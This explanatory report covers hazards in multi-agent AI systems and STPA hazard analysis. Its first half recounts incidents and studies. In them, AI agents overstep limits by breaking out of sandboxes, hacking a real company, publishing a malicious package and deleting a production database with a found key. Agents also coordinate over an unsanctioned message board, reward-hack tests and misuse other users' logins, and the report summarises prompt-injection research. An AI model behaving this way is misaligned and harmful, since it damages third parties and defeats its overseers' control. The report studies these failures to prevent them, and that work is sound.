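*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent loop as three repeated steps: plan, act and observe the outcome. A language model plans. A program around the model, the *harness*, turns its output into actions and feeds the results back to it.

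Suppose the grocery shop replaces its forecasting model with an agent that can read sales records, search the web, email suppliers and edit a file of shared notes. The old model computed a forecast from a fixed set of features. At each step *t*, the agent does this instead:

action(*t*) = model(context(*t*))

result(*t*), world(*t* + 1) = tool(action(*t*), world(*t*))

context(*t* + 1) = context(*t*) + action(*t*) + result(*t*)

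The *context* is all the text the model receives at a given step, including its instructions and the record of what it has done so far. The *world* is everything its tools can reach. The designers wrote most of the context the model receives at the first step, but by the tenth step the context may consist mainly of tool results.

One Monday the agent sees on the dairy's website that the dairy will close on Friday, so it doubles the yogurt order and writes "dairy closed Friday" in the shared notes. Nobody had listed the website as an input. The following week, a second agent, which schedules the delivery van, reads the undated note and cancels that Friday's collection. The shelf is empty again, although both agents acted sensibly on what they had read.

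### Twenty tools, 6,840 sequences of three

Designers can still list an agent's tools, but the order in which the agent uses them also matters. An agent that reads a customer's file and then sends an email can leak the file, while one that sends the email first cannot. With 20 tools, there are 380 ordered pairs of different tools and 6,840 ordered triples. A 21st tool adds 40 pairs and 1,140 triples. At one test a second, a tester could run the 6,840 triples in just under two hours, but all sequences of ten different tools would take about 21,000 years.

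These counts are crude, since most combinations are harmless. They also leave out what the tools return, and the same web search can return different text tomorrow. This complicates any hazard analysis, including STPA, because an analyst can list the tools but not everything they will return.

Tools that are safe alone can do harm in combination. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) describes an agent that reads a bank statement, a calendar, a contact list and a search history, and can infer something private that none of them contains. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) applies the same reasoning to permissions. A company may check each tool call against its rules and approve it, even though two approved calls together break a rule.

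When an agent saves notes, what it records during one task can affect how it handles later ones. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) treats an agent's memory as an input that shapes its later behavior, not just a log. According to *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026), ordinary conversations can gradually distort this memory until the distortion affects decisions about security.

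Settings can pass between agents too. In an example from *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026), one agent's preferences in a shared registry make a tool return dates with the year first, and a second agent calls the same tool expecting the month first. In ten trials the paper reports with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, contaminated preferences and instructions still affected the model at the tenth turn every time, but it consistently corrected false facts. That makes sense, because a model may be able to detect a false fact, but a preference for one date format isn't false.

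Anyone who can write something an agent will read can exploit this openness. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists web pages, code repositories, support tickets, emails and PDFs as places where someone can put instructions aimed at the agent instead of its user. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that planted text can outlast the request that brought it in and compromise a later one, even in agents that resist direct attacks. A hostile instruction can reach the shop's agent through web search, the same way as the dairy's closing notice. Removing web search would block both, but it would make the agent much less useful.

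### A package server becomes a message board

In 2026, agents at OpenAI used a server for installing software to communicate with each other. OpenAI was training and testing them in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. It intended most of the agents to work alone, and many had no permission to use the internet. But some tasks required extra software, so OpenAI gave the agents access to an internal package server that supplied it. Many of the sandboxes used the same login.

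OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to May 12, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and writing their own. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the shared login let the agents build this message board without having to exploit any vulnerability.

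The technical report also lists risks that the sandbox's network controls were meant to address: uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and poor visibility into what a model did on the network. The list, which may be incomplete, doesn't include messages between agents. OpenAI had considered how each agent could reach the outside world, but the server also connected the agents to one another.

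*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two types of risk. The first comes from an agent's connection to its tools and memory, and the second arises when one agent's output becomes another's input. At OpenAI, a tool that each agent could use separately created the second type of risk as soon as one agent left a file for another to find.

The agents later reached the internet through the server and took administrative control of it. On July 4 their heavy use crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By the next day agents had created a new board. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious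 activity on July 19, connected it to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20 and disclosed its involvement the next day. It reported no effect on its own customers' data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, three outside researchers from the AI evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimated that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched used the new board. Those agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

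Most of these agents were stuck. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the main test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board in late May, and on June 27 staff traced a security alert to it but advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI admits that the leaders handling the July outage did not understand the board's significance. By then, the problem resembled the unheeded memo before Three Mile Island more than an unknown coupling. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices, and that Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena.

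### Agents that were never told they had company

Agents can also connect through a shared service when they have no reason to cheat. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a place to store intermediate results. The instructions described the store as each agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents, but all four agents shared it.

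Two of the agents each had half of one problem. In one run, the first had to add the digits of 861298 (34) and the second had to add the digits of 659838 (39). Both had to report the product of the two sums, but neither had the other's number. Each checked the store, found it empty and saved its own sum. Then each checked again, found the other's sum and submitted the right answer, 1,326.

Both agents answered correctly in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment, and in 47 of 50 in a second version that another researcher built independently. When each agent had a private store instead, no run had both agents answering correctly.

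The instructions asked agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". After the researchers removed that line, agents running GPT-6 Astra read each other's entries in 1 of 50 runs, down from all 50. They still looked in the store at the start, when it was empty, but no longer went back. A developer could delete the line to shorten a prompt, or add it to make an agent more careful, without knowing that this would close or open a channel between agents.

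The remaining two agents were working on unrelated problems, but in the same run both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term". The second agent's 77 overwrote the first agent's 52. The first agent read back 77, noticed the mistake and submitted 52. An eighth term is easy to check, but an agent three hours into a programming job might not notice that a file had changed.

*CoAgent* (2026) describes this problem in systems that run several agents at once on the same files or servers. It cites an audit of more than 200 multi-agent runs that attributed over a third of failures to poor coordination between agents. That category includes cases where agents changed the same resource unaware of each other, but it also covers other failures, so the audit doesn't show how common such collisions are.

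### The simulation with an internet connection

OpenAI's agents had to get past controls to reach the internet. Claude models in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had an open connection from the start, although they were told in their instructions that they didn't.

In each test, the model had to break into a fictional organization's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environment, had left the machines online without either company knowing.

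One fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company and broke into its systems, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped after recognizing that the target was real.

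Anthropic found these incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs. At first it could reach only two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first review had missed.

Anthropic wrote the sentence about internet access into the prompt, so it was a specified input, but nobody modeled its dependence on another company's network settings. Changing those settings did not change the sentence, much as the till kept exporting a valid-looking price that no shopper paid. A false code comment about the network would not change what an ordinary program does, but an agent reads the sentence in its prompt and can use it to judge which actions are harmless.

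A tester could have caught the error by trying to open an outside website from the test machine. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or watching the logs during them, would have helped.

### A domain key that could delete a database

Agents can also gain authority that nobody meant to give them. PocketOS makes booking management software for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live production database that the company's customers depended on.

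In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane recounts how an agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted his company's production data. The agent was working in *staging*, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access key, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the volume in nine seconds. Crane had created that key to add and remove web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting production data.

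The next day, a Saturday, drivers arrived to pick up cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy because its recent backups had been stored with the data and had apparently disappeared too. Tom's Hardware quotes an April 27 message from Crane saying that Railway had recovered the data.

Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do. But Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower keys existed and the process for creating a key did not make the choice obvious. Most of the narrower keys Abdelwahab lists are limited to a workspace, project or environment, not to an action such as managing domains, so a key for PocketOS's production domains might still have been able to delete its production data.

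Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but when a program sent the same command, Railway deleted the volume at once. Immediate deletion suited scripts that engineers had written for a known purpose. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whatever the cause. Anthropic came to regret using what Claude had written to make strong claims about what Claude believed in its own incidents. The key should not have worked, whatever led the agent to send the command.

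Replit, which makes a programming tool, had a similar failure in July 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that an agent working in development had deleted production data. The company responded by separating development and production databases automatically.

An agent that shares a memory with other users' agents may come across someone else's credentials without looking for them. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) pooled 763 past logins from 99 simulated users in a shared memory. For 84.7% of the apps that tasks required, a search of this memory returned another user's login. The agents rarely used these logins. DeepSeek Flash did so in none of 60 runs with one wording of the notes and in three of 60 with another.

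In a harder version of the test, So and colleagues replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's. The table shows how many runs out of 35 used the wrong account.

| Model | Login listed as the user's own record | Note from an earlier session, no owner named | Same note, owner named |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 12 | 0 |
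| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 18 | 0 |

The setup was deliberately risky, so these figures aren't estimates of how often such mistakes happen in practice. But the last two columns differ only in whether the owner's name is included, and adding it almost eliminated the misuse. Recording the wrong owner brought much of it back. In 29 runs, the agent used another person's account and still passed the benchmark's official check, in one case after buying earbuds with that person's saved card.

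### Are these failures of alignment?

One could reasonably object that the agents behaved badly, and that the package server and the internet connection only gave them the chance. The incidents would then be failures of *alignment*, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

OpenAI's explanation partly supports the objection. The factors it lists include *reward hacking* (getting a good score without doing the task as intended), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and the agents' readiness to adopt each other's goals. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left, while others recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. OpenAI later found that the instructions and harness it uses in ChatGPT can make such break-ins over 100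 times less likely in the same test.

Anthropic has moved toward the alignment explanation. In July it saw its incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models had been misinformed. By September it had rerun parts of the tests with altered evidence and concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. Stronger hints that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5's behavior, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The false sentence in the prompt therefore can't fully explain the incidents. Yet Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the test machines had been offline.

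Both can be true, because the agent needs an open path and also has to take it. So and colleagues express the risk in their experiment as a product:

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(misuse, given exposure) × P(harm, given misuse)

The test in the first column of the table was designed to make exposure certain for Claude Sonnet 5. The model misused the login in 31 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 15 of those 31, so the risk was 1 × 31/35 × 15/31, or 43%. Closing the path reduces the first factor, exposure, to zero, and using a better-behaved model lowers the second, the rate of misuse.

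At OpenAI, the message board was an unmodeled coupling that let agents in separate sandboxes pool their discoveries, which a test of one agent alone would have missed. The coupling doesn't explain why they attacked another company to improve a test score, and the attack also depended on faults in the model. The PocketOS case also had both kinds of cause. A more careful agent would have asked before deleting anything, and a key limited to domains would have kept the careless one from doing harm.

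Persistence also makes obscure connections more dangerous. The till update affected the yogurt order by chance, but an agent stuck on a task may try one path after another, as an attacker would, even if it is only trying to finish. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to use the message board as they spent more effort on reasoning. An agent may therefore use a connection that an engineer dismissed because no normal program would use it.

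Better training may not be enough when there are many agents. If 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing an open channel, an average of 20 will misuse it. If training makes misuse 100 times less likely, the chance that at least one agent does it is still 18%. One may be enough if other agents can read what it leaves behind. OpenAI's second message board started with a single agent's request for help.

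## How does the hazard analysis method STPA work?

In most of the cases so far, people learned about a dependency when it caused damage. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for such problems on paper, while design changes are still inexpensive. Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, developed STPA for systems in which software, machines and people all affect one another. The standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). In STPA, an analyst decides what must not happen, draws a diagram of who controls what, lists the commands that could be dangerous, and works out how each could come about.

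### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A car rental company on the coast of Washington State once installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry and switched off their engines, the ferry's movement triggered the devices. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to pull the cars off. In this example from Leveson and Thomas, no part of the car failed. The device detected real movement and responded as its designers intended, but they hadn't thought of ferries.

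Leveson based STPA on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), her model of how accidents happen. In STAMP, safety is a control problem. Something has to keep the system within safe limits, and an accident happens when that control is inadequate. A broken part can cause this, but so can a false belief or a command that comes too late. Older models describe an accident as a chain of failures, so engineers who use them try to prevent accidents by making parts more reliable or putting barriers between one failure and the next.

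NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a more expensive example. As the spacecraft descended, it unfolded its legs, and the jolt set off sensors in its feet meant to detect the ground. The software most likely registered this as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 meters up. Engineers had expected false signals from the legs, but the software requirements didn't mention them. Leveson and Thomas suggest that a requirement to handle them may have seemed unnecessary, because the software didn't need to be running yet. Its programmers had started it early to spread the processor's work more evenly, which made it possible for a false signal from the legs to shut off the engines.

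### Starting from the parts

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) is an older and very common method that works in the opposite direction. An analyst lists the parts of a system, asks how each could fail, and traces the effects upward. Risktec's *What is Failure Modes and Effects Analysis?* describes it as a bottom-up technique that considers failures one by one. BSI's *Analysis techniques for system reliability* (2006) defines failure as an item losing the ability to provide its required function.

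For the rental cars, an FMEA might list a motion sensor that misses a theft, a sensor that falsely reports movement in a parked car, and a cut-off switch that sticks. The ferry case fits none of these, because the sensor was right and the switch worked.

An imaginative analyst could still have used FMEA to find the problem. The current international standard, IEC (2018), covers software, human action and the interfaces between them, so "disables a car that nobody is stealing" would be a reasonable entry. Someone who asked when that might happen could well think of a ferry. But FMEA directs attention to parts that don't meet their requirements, and in this case the requirement itself was flawed. An analyst using STPA would start from the customer who can't drive away and ask how that could happen.

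Thomas (2024) reports in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* that the safety assessment for Mars Polar Lander relied on failure-based methods and overlooked the missing software requirement. A team can use both STPA and failure-based methods such as FMEA, which is still a sensible way to check what happens when a sensor breaks.

### Step 1: Losses and hazards

A *loss* involves something that stakeholders value, such as a life, a spacecraft or a company's reputation. Leveson and Thomas define a *hazard* as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. For Mars Polar Lander, the loss is the mission, and the hazard could be "the lander falls too fast near the ground".

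A hazard must be something that the designers can control. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard because engineers can try to prevent it. The wind direction also affects whether people in the next town get hurt, but it is not a hazard because engineers can't control it.

The description of a hazard also shouldn't include its cause. "Brake failure" is too narrow, because an analyst who starts there may overlook other reasons a car can't stop. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing at most seven to ten hazards. The analyst then restates each one as a *constraint*, such as "the lander must not fall too fast near the ground". This applies the earlier argument about lifeboats, that designers can protect against sinking without listing every way to sink.

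### Step 2: The control structure

The *control structure* is a diagram of who or what controls each process, with commands going down and feedback coming up. A controller can be a program, a person or a government agency. Each has a *process model*, its internal picture of the process it controls, which it updates using feedback. In the lander, the command was the software's signal to shut off the engines, the feedback was the touchdown signal from the feet, and the process model had to track whether the craft was in the air.

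Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a Google program that marks closed roads on Google Maps. Whenever the program received a new list of closures, it compared it with the previous list and sent Maps only the differences. If 25th Street closed and the command to mark it got lost, the street would be on both lists at the next update, so the program would find no difference and never resend the command. Maps would keep sending drivers down a closed road even though every component worked as designed.

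In the program's process model, Maps always matched the last list, and the program got no feedback from Maps to correct the model. Google's engineers found the flaw with STPA and fixed it before it caused an incident.

The diagram shows commands and information. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it doesn't usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire spreads. This is a weakness when looking for unmodeled couplings. On the tanker in Perrow's book, oil seeped from the cargo into the engine room. The diagram wouldn't show this, because a leak is neither a command nor feedback, though an analyst could still find it later by asking what might start a fire in the engine room.

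### Step 3: Unsafe control actions

An *unsafe control action* is a command that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas sort these into four types, which they illustrate with an airliner's automatic brakes:

1. The controller doesn't give a command that the system needs. The brakes stay off after landing.
2. The controller gives a command that is dangerous. The brakes come on during takeoff.
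3. The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The brakes come on several seconds after they should.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The brakes release before the plane has slowed down.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". This is plausible for the forms a bad command can take, since a command is either missing or present, and a present one can be wrong in content, timing or duration. But a command is unsafe only in certain contexts, such as "during takeoff", and the four categories don't guarantee that an analyst will think of every context. The lander was either in the air or on the ground, so the list of contexts was short. Someone analyzing a spam filter has to consider far more.

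Analysts using STPA don't estimate how likely an unsafe control action is, and they can't drop one just because a backup exists. This prevents a team from dismissing a citywide power failure as an edge case before anyone has worked out its effects. The team ends up with a long list and no probabilities to rank it by, but each entry is linked to a loss, and people can rank the losses.

### Step 4: Loss scenarios

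A *loss scenario* describes what could cause an unsafe control action, or what could lead to a hazard even though the controller gave the right command. Thomas divides scenarios into four classes by which part of the control loop goes wrong. The table applies them to an example from Klein and colleagues, in which a new version of an online service produces errors and an engineer should *roll it back* (restore the previous version).

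| Part of the loop | Question for the analyst | One possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Why would the engineer see the errors and not roll back? | Two teams share the duty, and each expects the other to act |
| Feedback | Why would the engineer not learn of the errors? | The alerts go to the wrong group |
| Control path | Why would the rollback not reach the service? | Another release is in progress and blocks it |
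| Controlled process | Why would the rollback arrive but not work? | The old version needs a server that someone has since switched off |

The last answer is a good example of an unmodeled coupling. Whoever switched off the server had checked that the current version didn't need it, but didn't know that the engineers would need it to roll back to an earlier version.

Outside influences enter the analysis here. Thomas's diagram of the control loop has labels for an "unidentified or out-of-range disturbance" acting on the controlled process and for outside information that is wrong or missing. The causes Leveson and Thomas list include a sensor that loses power, unanticipated conditions around a sensor, and feedback that arrives late or doesn't exist. The dim Thai clinics would fit under conditions around a sensor, and Cloudflare's duplicated rows under wrong information.

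A label for an unidentified disturbance doesn't tell the analyst what it is, though, so the analyst still has to ask someone, as Thomas recommends. His slides give sample answers from experts on a real project, who needed less than 15 minutes. For Mars Polar Lander, the analyst would have learned that the touchdown sensors responded to vibration, and then asked what could make the feet vibrate in midair. The engineers who designed the legs could have answered at once.

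This suits a coupling that somebody in another department already knows about. If nobody knows about it, STPA still produces a good question, but the experts may not be able to answer it. Leveson and Thomas also warn against listing single causes, such as "sensor failure", instead of describing a whole scenario. A list of causes doesn't show how they combine, which reduces the analysis to something like an FMEA.

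### Google's quota cut

Google started using STPA in 2020. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), an article for the computing association USENIX, uses the method to explain an outage from 2021. Google gives some of its internal services a quota, a limit on the computing resources each may use. An automatic tool monitors their usage, and if a service consistently uses less than its quota, the tool reduces the quota to save resources.

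The tool has one command to analyze, "reduce the quota", which is unsafe if the new quota is smaller than the service needs. Engineers had already looked closely at how the tool calculated a new quota, but they understood less well where the usage figure came from. Several programs collected the data, and complicated logic combined it. If the resulting figure was too low, the tool would work correctly and still give the service too small a quota.

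In 2021, the tool received a wrong usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below the service's actual usage. As a safeguard, Google's system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that a person could step in if the number was wrong. But it sent no notice that a reduction was pending. When the delay ended, the smaller quota took effect and caused a significant outage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the service used 1,000 processors but the collectors reported 300. The service would have kept running on its old quota for the whole delay, and its performance would have looked normal to anyone watching for failures. An engineer who checked for the hazard, a pending quota below actual use, would have had weeks to fix it, possibly with just a message to the service's owner.

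Falzone and Treynor Sloss say their STPA work often finds that the feedback is less well understood than the commands. They present their analysis of the tool before they describe the outage, but they don't say whether they did the analysis before the outage happened. The case therefore shows how STPA explains a failure, but is weaker evidence that it can predict one.

### Robotaxis in a blackout, analyzed in hindsight

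The following STPA of remote confirmation for robotaxis is this report's own, written in hindsight from public accounts of the San Francisco blackout. Leveson has a separate method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), for accidents that have already happened. STPA is more useful here because it shows at what point in the analysis someone working before December 2025 would have needed to think of the power grid.

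For step 1, take one loss and one hazard:

- Loss L-1: Someone dies or suffers a serious injury because emergency help arrives late.
- Hazard H-1: A robotaxi blocks a traffic lane for more than two minutes when it could have moved on or pulled over. [L-1]

The loss is realistic, since San Francisco's filing to the state regulator lists three events in which robotaxis directly affected the fire department's response. The two-minute limit is somewhat arbitrary and comes from the threshold Waymo used to count its stopped cars.

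An analyst can identify H-1 at this first step without thinking of the power grid. H-1 doesn't mention electricity or traffic signals, and its wording would be the same if the concern were a flood or a street parade. The corresponding constraint is that robotaxis must not block a lane for more than two minutes if they can avoid it.

Waymo hasn't published its full control structure, so the one for step 2 is a simplified guess.

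| Controller | Commands | Feedback the controller needs |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Open or suspend the service, set the number of agents | How many cars are waiting, and for how long |
| Remote agent | Confirm that a car may proceed | The car's question and pictures of the scene |
| Driving software | Drive on, stop or pull over | Sensor readings |

The structure leaves out Waymo's Event Response Team, which The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) describes as the only remote staff who can move a stopped car. It also treats a confirmation as a command, even though the car can reject the confirmation. STPA allows this because a controller's authority in the diagram doesn't guarantee that its commands will be followed.

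The electric utility isn't in the table. It gives Waymo's cars no commands, and the traffic signals it powers are part of the surroundings. An analyst could add the utility as an outside influence, but step 2 doesn't require it.

Step 3 produces one unsafe control action of each type:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The agent doesn't confirm while a car waits at an intersection it could cross [H-1] |
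| Given | UCA-2: The agent confirms while the road beyond the intersection is full [H-1] |
| Wrong time | UCA-3: The agent confirms more than two minutes after a car has stopped at an intersection it could cross [H-1] |
| Wrong duration | UCA-4: The managers keep the service open too long after cars begin asking faster than agents can answer [H-1] |

A confirmation is a single message and has no duration, so UCA-4 concerns a command from the managers. An agent could also cause a crash by confirming while another vehicle is crossing. H-1 doesn't cover crashes, so the analyst would have to go back and add a second hazard. All the companies that Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office doubts this because of a federal investigation into a Waymo incident.

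UCA-3 describes much of what went wrong on December 20. The analyst identifies it by asking whether a confirmation could come too late, still without considering the power supply.

In step 4, the analyst asks why. Here are two scenarios:

- Scenario 1, for UCA-3: A car sends a clear question at once, but the agents are busy because a power failure has darkened the signals across a district and hundreds of cars are asking the same thing.
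- Scenario 2, for UCA-4: The managers keep the service open because they believe the surge will soon pass. They can't see how many cars are waiting, or someone outside the company has told them that conditions will soon return to normal.

In Scenario 1, the analyst must think of the power grid. The method leads the analyst to ask why the agents would be busy, but it doesn't supply the answer. An analyst might think only of staff illness or a big concert. Tests with a single car would not help, because the wait is caused by the other cars. The connection itself is fast, with Waymo reporting a median delay of only 150 milliseconds from a car to its American agents and 250 milliseconds to those abroad.

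An analyst can come up with scenario 2 without thinking of the grid, because the managers' beliefs matter in any surge. The scenario also resembles Waymo's explanation involving the utility's optimistic estimates.

Other scenarios involve the rest of the control loop. A lost connection would keep an agent's answer from reaching the car. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested that the cars might have received the answers but rejected all the recommendations. An analyst would have had to consider both possibilities beforehand.

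The unsafe control actions and scenarios lead to four requirements:

1. If a car gets no answer within a set time, it must clear the lane or cross under its own rules. [UCA-1, UCA-3]
2. An agent must not confirm unless there is room for the car beyond the intersection. [UCA-2]
3. The company must be able to answer, within two minutes, every car that a single outside event could cause to ask, or must reduce the number that ask. [Scenario 1]
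4. Managers must see how many cars are waiting, and must stop new trips when the number passes a set limit, whatever they expect to happen next. [Scenario 2]

Only the third requirement depends on the grid, because its size depends on the largest event the analyst has imagined. If the cars all ask at about the same time,

agents needed = cars asking × minutes per answer / minutes a car may wait

If each answer takes 30 seconds and every stopped car needs one within two minutes, one agent can handle four cars. A broken signal that stops 10 cars then requires three agents, and a blackout that stops 800 requires 200. Waymo's roughly 70 agents could answer about 280 cars in that time if they had nothing else to do. An analyst who had considered only broken signals would have concluded that 70 agents were more than enough.

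Waymo took the other option in the third requirement when it began giving its cars information about blackouts so that fewer of them would send requests. The first requirement applies whatever the cause, as does Aurora's rule for its trucks.

The first requirement could have been identified without hindsight. Earlier in 2025, Smith had written that he didn't know what Waymo's cars did while they waited for remote help. He wrote that if a car paused in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belonged in level 3 of the industry's automation scale, for cars that still need a person ready to take over, rather than level 4, for cars that can reach safety by themselves.

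## How well does STPA find hazards in practice?

STPA's advocates make strong claims for it. Leveson writes in *An STPA Primer* (2013) that the causes STPA identifies are a "superset" of those that other methods identify. Engineers at Google say it finds "unknown unknowns". Holthaus defines these in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* as risks that people are unaware of and aren't looking for. Klein and colleagues, also at Google, promise a comprehensive list of the ways a system can suffer a loss.

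If the superset claim is about what real teams find, one hazard that another method finds and STPA misses would refute it. Leveson could be making the weaker claim that STPA's questions can lead a good analyst to any cause, given enough time. That may well be true, but it doesn't help a team that has three weeks. The claim about unknown unknowns is easier to satisfy than it sounds. By Holthaus's definition, the till's rounding rule was an unknown unknown to the grocery shop, even though the till's maker knew about it.

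The primer also points out that few people have scientifically evaluated the older methods, most of which are more than 50 years old. The weak evidence for STPA is therefore not a reason to prefer an older method such as FMEA.

### Twenty-one students in Stuttgart

*UMich Aero Lecture* cites controlled studies as showing that STPA finds more scenarios than older techniques. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) ran one such study, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, and knew of no earlier experiment like it. They compared STPA with FMEA and with fault tree analysis, in which an analyst starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it.

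The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most with little experience of safety analysis, in three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time: a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. The students trained for two hours in each method and had two hours for each task. Each group then agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software.

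| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Types of requirement covered, out of ten | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 3, 3 and 6 | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 5, 6 and 8 | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 6, 7 and 8 | 116 |

The numbers of types, shown from lowest to highest, follow from the published averages and standard deviations.

STPA produced the longest lists, but the shares are little help in judging how much the methods' lists overlap. They add up to exactly 100% before rounding, so either no two methods ever produced the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the researchers counted a shared requirement once for each method that produced it.

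Comparing the types of requirement each method covered, such as those concerning missing input or missing feedback, is a better test of the superset claim. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's formula counts only types that at least one method found. If they applied it as written, every STPA list lacked two to four types that another method covered. However, different students used each method on a given system, so some of these gaps may be due to differences between the students.

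The STPA groups listed 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups, but they also worked 23% longer. If the FMEA groups had worked another 22 minutes at the same pace, they would have closed about two thirds of the gap. People usually slow down as the easy ideas run out, so STPA probably had a real lead. The difference was statistically significant, but it rests on only three lists per method.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner don't say which requirements each method missed, and they had no record of real accidents to check the lists against. So their experiment can't show whether STPA's extra requirements were the important ones.

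### A car's brakes and a nuclear plant's pool

By contrast, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that the two methods gave similar results. They applied FMEA to a system that warns a driver about an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond, then compared the outcome with an STPA analysis of the same system, which Sulaman and others had published in 2014.

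Their FMEA covered software as well as broken parts, and the causes it considered included interface errors, timing constraints and signals between hardware and software. One example was a false activation of the brakes caused by a defect in the software that determines brake pressure. This supports the view that an imaginative analyst can find interaction problems with FMEA too. But the STPA had already been published, so the FMEA analysts could have learned from it, which would make the two sets of results more alike.

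*Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) compares the hazards STPA found in a backup water system at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant with those already identified for the plant's risk model. Operators can use the system to pump more water into the spent fuel pool if normal cooling fails and the pool starts to boil. The existing risk model drew on an FMEA, which listed 40 ways the system's 27 components could fail, and a separate study of human error, which listed four operator mistakes. The STPA found all 40 component failures, as well as scenarios similar to the four mistakes.

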